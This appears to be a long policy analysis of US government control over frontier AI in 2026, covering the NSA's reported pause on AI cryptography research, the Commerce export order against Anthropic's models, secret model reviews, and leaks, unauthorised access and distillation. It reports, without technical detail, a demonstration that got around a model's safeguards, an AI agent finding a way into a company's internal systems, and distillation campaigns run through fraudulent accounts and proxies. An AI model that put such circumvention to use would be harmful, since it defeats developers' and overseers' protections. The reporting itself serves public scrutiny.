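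Two longer accounts followed on 6 December. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios, traces the matter to private conversations that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did.

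Reuters reported that all three had. Its article, reprinted by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relied on two people familiar with the matter. One said that Anthropic had been holding back since October, and both said that Google had almost stopped its cryptography research in November. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to requests for comment, and OpenAI pointed to the joint statement.

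The two people also described rules that the NSA was considering and had shown to the companies:

- People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking discovery made with AI.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption methods.

Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. The government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. The voluntary review of cryptography papers that began in 1981 was much milder because authors could ignore it.

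OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast broadcast that day that code-breaking research was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". His comments support the reports that officials were directing the work, but they do not confirm the details of the pause or the proposed rules.

By 7 December, large companies and independent experts were publicly arguing that research controls would harm national security (Geller, 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*). The NSA had not announced any rules, and *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) still described their enforcement as an open question.

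### Would secrecy buy enough time?

The best argument for secrecy is that replacing encryption is slow. If the companies published a working method of breaking current encryption today, attackers could use it long before most hospitals and banks had switched to something safer. A June executive order gives federal agencies until 2030 to move their most important systems to post-quantum methods for exchanging keys, until 2031 to do the same for digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish.

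VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to advance. Keeping existing findings secret doesn't remove this risk, since somebody still has to store them, but a pause at least stops the companies from producing more that could be stolen.

Foreign competition limits how long secrecy can work. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Another person told Reuters that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates concern models in general, so they don't show that a Chinese laboratory would find the same weaknesses in 90 days. But even if it took two years, most federal agencies would still be replacing their systems.

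Two American companies separately found weaknesses, which also suggests that others could. However, the companies did not say whether they had found the same ones.

The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later. New encryption cannot protect messages they have already copied, so each month that an organisation keeps using a weak method adds to what they may one day read. This is another reason to warn people early, though not necessarily to publish the method of attack.

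The NSA warned people early, which VandeHei says was sooner than the companies expected. It advised operators of sensitive networks to find and remove several common encryption methods, without saying that anyone had broken or weakened them. Outsiders still tried to work out the secret from the list, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Any advice specific enough to help defenders set priorities also gives attackers clues.

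*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) warns that frightened organisations could rush to replace their encryption without enough planning or testing, and take important systems offline. More detail about the weakness would help them decide which systems can wait. The government could name the affected methods without revealing how to attack them, but neither it nor the companies have publicly explained why they have not done so.

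### Researchers, open testing and the NSA's two jobs

Requiring clearances would most affect researchers without US citizenship, who normally cannot get one. American AI companies employ experts from around the world, so they would have to seek exemptions or reserve important research for American staff. One of Reuters' sources said the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it. A company that lost those people would also become worse at finding weaknesses, which would hurt the defenders the rules are meant to help.

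A pause also conflicts with how cryptographers decide which encryption methods to trust. They cannot prove that most methods are secure, so they publish them and let other experts try to break them for years. Anthropic and OpenAI made this point in their joint statement, which cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

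This matters more now because the government is urging everyone to adopt new standards. Anthropic's lattice papers did not break them, but the company said the results lowered its long-term confidence in one kind of mathematics that such methods use. If the strongest American models are no longer used to look for weaknesses just as organisations switch, a serious flaw in a new standard may be found only after organisations have spent years installing it. A small team working with the NSA could continue some of the testing, but outsiders would have to take its results on trust.

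The NSA is an awkward choice to receive those results first because it both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones. It could use a weakness against other countries while the rest of the world still relied on the affected method. Soghoian told Reuters that you never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots" (Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*). He has also asked whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses, which nobody without access to classified information can answer.

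One practical argument for involving the NSA anyway is that, according to VandeHei, it is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the leading models and handle an encryption crisis. Its public warning is also some evidence that its protective side had influence, since an agency that wanted only to exploit the weaknesses would have had little reason to urge others to replace their encryption quickly. But that evidence is weaker because at least two private companies already knew about the weaknesses, so the NSA could not have expected to keep them to itself for long.

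### Who took part in the decision

The companies that made the discoveries and the US government decided together what to tell the public. The NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office signed the government's statement. Others, including Britain's cyber agency, had advance information. Cloudflare's chief executive said that his company, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, also received a briefing.

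NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, had a surprisingly small public role. Late on 3 December it posted a short statement that urged a faster move to post-quantum methods but did not name any affected methods. Soghoian notes that NIST expressed confidence in its new standards after assessing the research Anthropic had reported. That research appears to be the published lattice papers, not the secret findings.

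Most academic cryptographers had no part in the decision, and Soghoian believes those who know the details are sworn to secrecy. If they speak, they risk losing access to information about the biggest event of their careers. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers, let them talk, and have NIST speak for it instead of the NSA.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not say whether the Equities Review Board had considered their findings. The board's rules mainly cover flaws the government discovers. When a private company discovers one, agencies are supposed to protect the information and, where appropriate, encourage the company to disclose it. If the board did consider the findings, the Commerce Department (which includes NIST), the Treasury and the State Department would each have had a vote. If it did not, the NSA and the companies may have decided whether to disclose them without even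 that limited debate within the government.

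## When the government overrides a company's access decision

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI largely decided who could use their strongest models. That month, President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary review of such models. The Commerce Department also issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off two of them, and officials asked OpenAI to limit another to customers the officials had approved. The government has since relied mostly on private requests, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a company or an official made a decision.

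### The executive order of 2 June

Trump had planned to sign a similar order in late May. In *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, Lennett (2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony after overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, the presidential adviser David Sacks and others. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, which the final order cut to 30.

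The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can attack computer systems. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers who take part can ask whether a model they are still building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and officials choose those partners together, and the partners use their early access partly to strengthen critical infrastructure.

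The order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners and no date by which the public should get a model. It also does not specify what happens if officials think a model is too dangerous to release. Like the classification order's rule on doubt, it creates no rights enforceable in court.

The White House included a clause that nothing in the order's section on AI models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the clause limits only what agencies can do under that section. The order does not change their other legal powers, including the Commerce Department's existing power to require export licences.

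Critics disagreed about how voluntary the review would be. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that a voluntary order did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the voluntary label a "fiction". In a law firm briefing, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warned that companies that stayed out might find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government applied much stronger pressure.

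### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its partners on 9 June. According to an administration official cited in Axios' *Scoop*, another company then claimed to have got around the safeguards. The administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

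Customers had no warning. *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (Rothrock, 2026), a sworn statement for a later court case, describes the order's effect on Legion LegalTech, a small American company that makes drafting software for lawyers. Rothrock, its chief executive, was in the middle of four large projects and learned of the order when Fable 5 stopped working. He states that the department had given Anthropic ninety minutes' notice. If Legion had already launched a product that depended on the model, its customers would have lost that product too, possibly just before a court deadline.

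Anthropic and the government gave very different accounts of the safeguard failure. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the security concern. The company said it had seen a demonstration of a narrow way around the safeguards, which revealed a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic argued that if such a failure justified recalling a model, almost no developer could release a new one.

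Sacks described a much more serious failure. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the failure, and that it made a cyber weapon operable. In this account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the safeguards or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls only when the company refused. News reports identified the partner as Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power.

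Neither side published enough evidence to settle the matter. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 is a good argument, because restricting Fable 5 would achieve little if attackers could get the same help elsewhere. But a demonstration that reveals minor flaws does not rule out that the same method could reveal serious ones, and Fable 5's safeguards were the main thing keeping the public from using Mythos 5's abilities. Amazon also had a reason not to raise a false alarm about Anthropic, because it had invested in the company.

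On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick exempted some users of Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. The exemption covered organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not cover Fable 5.

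The first letter had restricted only foreign persons. But because Anthropic had shut out everyone, the exemption in practice determined which American organisations could use Mythos 5. The department did not publish the list. Legion was not on it, and Rothrock never learned how officials had chosen. Anthropic described those on the list as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, so foreign members of Project Glasswing apparently had to wait.

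The same day, OpenAI announced that only customers the administration had approved could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government had asked for this limit and approved access customer by customer. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The company complied anyway, and expected to make the model more widely available within weeks.

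The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on Tuesday 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that access was back the next day. It is still unclear why officials changed their minds. On 12 June, the official cited by Axios had said that the model must stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributed the decision to security commitments by Anthropic. These explanations may all be true, but they don't show another developer how to avoid a similar order.

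S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. Kessler's quoted words were slightly less definite. He said that for such letters officials "don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as for a licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences. An application to sell one product to one foreign buyer may therefore get a wider review than an order affecting every user of a model.

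Kessler denied that the order was "based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive and said the government had assessed the risk itself. When pressed on who had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The department has not published that assessment, so outsiders cannot compare it with Anthropic's account.

### Did the Commerce Department have the power?

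The department used an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a public rule. It had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop American companies from supplying chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes this method as familiar but the order's reach as unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

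Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which let outside lawyers examine its legal basis. In it, Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

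The military-intelligence rule is a poor fit for a worldwide order. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown thinks that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But it knows of no earlier case in which that worry justified requiring a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The order covers people with no apparent link to foreign military intelligence, such as a Canadian engineer writing software for American lawyers.

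The emerging-technology section has no such list of countries, so it is a better basis for a broad order. However, it provides for several departments to identify emerging technologies together, which is awkward for the government if, as Kessler testified, no interagency review took place.

Both provisions also apply only if there is an export. For foreign users inside the United States, the department would have to show that letting them query the model counts as releasing technology or source code to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this "a considerable stretch", because users see only the model's answers, not its weights, design or source code. The department explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology.

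In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had also taken the view that using a program over the internet is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions for years, and Mayer Brown noted on 30 June that they were still on the bureau's website.

One point in the government's favour is that a customer can learn a lot about a model by querying it. A competitor can send huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Under the export rules, however, giving object code, the version of software that a computer runs, to a foreign person inside the country is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that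 the possibility of distillation, which is also laborious, should not make access to a model a release either.

Rozenshtein suggests a more promising argument. Export law can control information needed to develop or use a controlled product, such as equipment or software for cyberattacks, so an answer that explained how to build such a product might be controlled technology. This would justify a rule about dangerous answers, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, even for drafting a contract. To defend a complete ban on this basis, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block the dangerous answers, which was what was in dispute.

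The department's claim is strongest over the weights. Customers never receive the weights, so a rule about them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that those employees might include some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

Congress has considered giving the department clearer authority. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown sees it as a sign that the department lacks this power now. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

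The department could have written a more general rule. Mayer Brown suggests publishing technical thresholds in export law's temporary category for new technologies, so that every developer would know which models worried the government. That would probably have taken longer than writing the letter, but officials could have started on it once the letter had gone out, despite the emergency.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

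Legion sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked for an immediate order restoring access. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the department had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The argument about authority was sensible because courts rarely review whether an export official judged a risk correctly, but they can review whether Congress gave the official the power to act.

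Legion also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", a category that includes publications and films. Congress has protected such materials from some economic sanctions, but in a different statute from the one Lutnick cited.

The court never ruled, because Legion voluntarily dismissed the case after the department withdrew the order on 30 June. As in the dispute over the hydrogen bomb article, the government dropped its restriction before judges could define the limits of its power. No court decision prevents the department from sending the same letter to another company, and a customer who objected would have to start a new case.

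Rothrock told the court in the later case that Legion had lost its best development model for eighteen days, but that the lasting problem was uncertainty. Legion had to consider moving engineers from new products to building backups with other companies' models. A published rule, even a strict one, would have let the company plan. Rothrock's developers are in Canada, and the June order had treated citizens of a close ally the same as those of an adversary.

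### The framework that officials finished in August

Agencies completed the voluntary framework by the order's deadline at the start of August but did not publish it. A White House official acknowledged that the documents were unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (quoted in Protect Democracy's *Complaint*, 2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sued for the documents on 1 September.

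The government has classified the benchmark and its thresholds, which is easy to justify because a detailed test of hacking ability could help someone build a better hacking model. It is much harder to justify withholding which companies take part, what they have agreed to, how officials choose trusted partners and what law the framework relies on. Officials can withhold an unclassified document without the stated reason and declassification instructions that a classified one must carry.

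OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft of the rules and sent joint comments, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, which draws on a Politico report. They wanted to keep comparing versions of a model during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. The companies had good reason to comment on rules they would have to follow, but smaller developers and customers had no similar chance.

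The framework reportedly excludes open models, which avoids asking developers to restrict something that anyone can download. But nobody can reverse the release of an open model, so a 30-day review before publication would be more useful there than for a hosted model, which the company can still switch off.

The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* reports that the official would not say how the government will disclose test results or whether it has decided which measurements to use. The government may even have started publishing less about testing. In a June letter, Senator Ted Budd asked about reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had been told to stop publishing its findings on advanced models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

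Congress had not seen the rules either. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days. Two days later, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described lawmakers attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

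Protect Democracy reached an agreement with the government that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later refused to produce key documents anyway. If the framework is unclassified, the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for properly classified secrets should not protect it. One of the Act's other exemptions, for confidential business information, might cover parts of a company's agreement, but it would be a weak reason to hide the government's own criteria.

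### Requests that leave no public record

Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that by July officials were already choosing who could use new models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official replied that the White House did not approve private companies' releases. Yet OpenAI had announced three weeks earlier that only customers approved by the administration could use GPT-5.6 Sol. The two statements can both be literally true if officials approved customers but not the release itself, though the difference would matter very little to a customer left off the list.

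At a hearing that month, a congressman asked Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's path. A developer that hears this may reasonably doubt that the path is voluntary and hesitate to refuse.

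In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British government testers until American officials had reviewed them, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Officials wanted to make sure US systems were secure first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". The request gave American officials priority over a friendly government's safety testers, but it did not end British testing. In December the UK AI Security Institute described its tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

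On 6 December VandeHei reported that the administration had privately "rejected or pulled back several models", and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. VandeHei did not name the models or the sources. The report also does not specify whether these models include Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose restrictions were already public, or whether "rejected" means that officials forbade a release or persuaded a company to delay it.

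If officials did reject models, the government has been running an approval system much like the one the June order said it did not authorise. VandeHei compares it to "a secret regulatory regime" but praises the government and companies for acting before a crisis. Both reactions are reasonable, because an early warning from the NSA may prevent a disaster, but outsiders cannot check whether officials stopped the right models or treated competitors equally.

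### When Anthropic restricted the Pentagon

In most of these cases, officials wanted a company to let fewer people use its models. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began because the company limited the military's use of Claude, prohibiting autonomous lethal warfare and mass surveillance of Americans (Beck, 2026, *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Defense officials insisted on access for all lawful military uses, according to Law Commentary's *Anthropic Sues Trump Administration Over Pentagon Blacklisting of Its AI Technology*.

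In a democracy, elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how the armed forces fight, and a supplier's terms are an odd place to settle military policy. But a company has a reasonable interest in refusing work it thinks its product cannot do safely. In a letter to the court quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*, dozens of researchers at OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's competitors, supported Anthropic on this point, arguing that current systems cannot reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting.

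The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems, although it could have bought a different company's model. Anthropic claimed the designation threatened billions of dollars in revenue. On 9 March it sued in California, and it also filed a separate challenge in the federal appeals court in Washington because the government had used two different laws.

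The courts have so far disagreed. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, when the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer described both decisions in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

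The majority in Washington accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Any company that hosts a model has that ability. It lets Anthropic block a dangerous request or cut off a customer who misuses Mythos, and in June Anthropic used it to comply with the export order within hours by switching both models off. If the ruling stands, a company's ability to restrict its own product could count against it whenever the government is the customer.

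The dispute also made it harder to trust the June export order. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models with comparable abilities. Some observers suspected a campaign against Anthropic. OpenAI's restriction two weeks later is evidence that officials had wider security concerns. But the government requested that restriction, whereas it issued Anthropic an order after the company had refused a request. Because the government has not published its criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the order was a security judgment or a punishment.

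### Who answers for a decision made at officials' request?

Constitutional limits generally do not bind private companies, but under the state-action doctrine courts sometimes treat a private decision as the government's own. The Supreme Court set a demanding test in *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), a case about nursing homes that moved patients to cheaper care. The government must have coerced the private party or encouraged it so strongly that the law should regard the choice as the state's. Officials' approving of the decision or going along with it is not enough.

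Officials can also break the law by pressuring a private company, even if the company does not become part of the state. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group accused Maria Vullo, New York's top insurance regulator, of pushing insurers to drop it because of its views. It alleged that she had told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would overlook some of their other violations if they helped. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that Vullo had violated the First Amendment if these allegations were true. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not threaten a company to make it punish the group's speech.

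The lower courts had distinguished persuasion from coercion by looking at an official's words and tone, whether the official had power over the company, whether the company understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The justices found these factors useful but treated none as decisive.

OpenAI's decision in June has some of these features. The Commerce Department had power over the company's business, and OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose two products after refusing a request. Kessler spoke openly of consequences in a remark about the bureau's tools, though this came some weeks later. But OpenAI described the limit as a temporary step towards a wider release, and nobody has published a threat that officials made to the company.

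A customer left out of GPT-5.6 Sol would face a more basic problem, because *Vullo* protects people from officials who want to suppress their speech, and there is no sign that officials excluded customers because of their opinions. The customer would need to show that the Constitution protects access to a particular company's model. An existing customer with a contract, as Legion had, might argue that the government took away a property right without fair procedure, but an applicant who had never had access could hardly make that argument.

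The researchers affected by the reported pause in cryptography work have a stronger case on this point, since publishing mathematics is speech. But they would have to prove that officials caused the pause. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs could not show that this pressure, rather than the companies' own policies, was likely to limit their posts. Anthropic and OpenAI had their own reasons to be careful with code-breaking research, so a court might well reach the same result.

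Officials have a more direct role when they help choose individual users, as they do for the highest tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Courts can treat a company as acting for the state when the two make a decision jointly. If an official rejected a security firm because its owner had criticised the president, the firm would have a strong claim against the government, even if Anthropic sent the rejection. But the firm would first have to find out why it was rejected, and the program does not guarantee an explanation.

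Winning damages is even harder. In 2025 an appeals court dismissed the remaining claims against Vullo because earlier cases had not made it clear enough that her alleged conduct was unlawful. Officials commonly use this defence. A court can also order the government to stop, but only if someone learns of the pressure in time. The Administrative Procedure Act is little help against an informal request because it generally covers final decisions with legal consequences.

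The company that agrees to a request is no easier to hold responsible. It can tell an excluded customer that the government asked for the limit, and officials can reply that the company was free to refuse. A confidential agreement could even prevent the company from disclosing the request. The June export order was harsher than the request to OpenAI, but it was signed and dated and stated its legal basis, so Legion was able to sue eleven days after losing access. A customer left out of GPT-5.6 Sol three days later had no order to challenge.

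## Leaks, rediscovery and the end of a restriction

A restriction works only while nobody outside it has the same information or capability. Outsiders can gain either through leaks, theft, copying by competitors or independent discovery. Once they do, the restriction mostly burdens the people who obey it, until somebody lifts it.

### How two famous secrets ended

James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, concluded in 1970 that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Two colleagues then found practical methods, Clifford Cocks in 1973 and Malcolm Williamson in 1974. GCHQ kept all of this secret, but outside researchers rediscovered it without any leak. Diffie and Hellman published the principle in 1976, along with a method much like Williamson's, and in 1977 three researchers at MIT invented RSA, which closely resembles Cocks's method. The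 British were six years ahead on the idea but only two to four years ahead on the working methods. GCHQ did not acknowledge the work until December 1997, 21 years after the idea became public.

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, from the first test in July 1945 to the Soviet test on 29 August 1949. The CIA had thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed design, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the American one. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet program a year or two. In 1951 Soviet scientists tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design, so better security would probably only have delayed them. The United States had also revealed one of the most useful facts, that a bomb was possible, by using it. Anthropic similarly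 showed its competitors what was possible when it announced in April 2026 what Mythos Preview could do.

A single leak or rediscovery can end a restriction, as with Hansen's letter about the hydrogen bomb or the copies of PGP that reached other countries.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos

A few members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this two weeks later, citing one unnamed person and documents. The group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site. The group reportedly used the login of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that the group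 guessed the model's location from Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had learned by breaching Mercor, an AI training startup.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems, and said it had no sign that the activity had reached its own systems. In late April, it had still not confirmed how the group got in or whether it had cut off the access, according to the technology site VKTR. The group reportedly did not use the model for hacking.

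David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought a leak was inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. That worry is reasonable for any large program. Lindner also concluded that China must already have gained access, but offered no evidence.

Governments have the same problem with insiders. In 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard member with a Top Secret clearance, who had posted classified documents on Discord for months. The Mythos group reportedly used the same chat service. Anthropic can block a stolen login, but officials could not retrieve the documents from everyone who had saved them.

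A stolen copy of the weights would be as hard to recall as those documents. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted a download link on a public forum. There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen the weights of a Mythos model. But AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that in October 2026 researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. They reached some sales, personnel and IT data, but Anthropic said they had not reached its weights, source code or customers' conversations, and that it closed the route the day Cathedral reported it.

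### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, without stealing anything from the company's servers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, a number a busy programmer could easily reach.

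By September, Anthropic was accusing seven laboratories in China of distilling Claude, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). That month, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory describes requests sent through resellers and proxy services that hid who was sending them, and software that automatically switched to another route when a company blocked one.

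It is much less clear how much hacking ability the copiers gained. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of two American models, but Z.ai did not respond when asked, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). A public model that refuses to write exploits gives a copier few to learn from, but it still provides plenty of good programming, which is much of what a hacking model needs. Anthropic treats distillation as one of the four riskiest uses it limits in the public Fable 5, along with cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*.

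### How far behind are the open models?

Once a developer publishes the weights of a comparable model, nobody needs to steal or copy the restricted one. To measure how long that takes, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open models with earlier closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The comparison used 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, with five attempts at each. AISI also ran each model ten times through "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests of GLM-5.2. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives the newest figure, based on an index of hacking ability.

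| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, index | The best of 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |

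AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for models released from January to September 2025, so the gap had narrowed by the summer of 2026. Barry's figure for GLM-5.3 is higher, but it comes from different tests, so it does not show that the gap has widened again. On general ability, open models have been about four months behind on average since January, according to Epoch AI.

These lags probably overstate the time defenders have, because a determined attacker would work to get the best performance out of the open models, and AISI did little of this. The open models are also cheaper: a full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the other hand, the simulation had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

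### Can other models now do what Mythos did?

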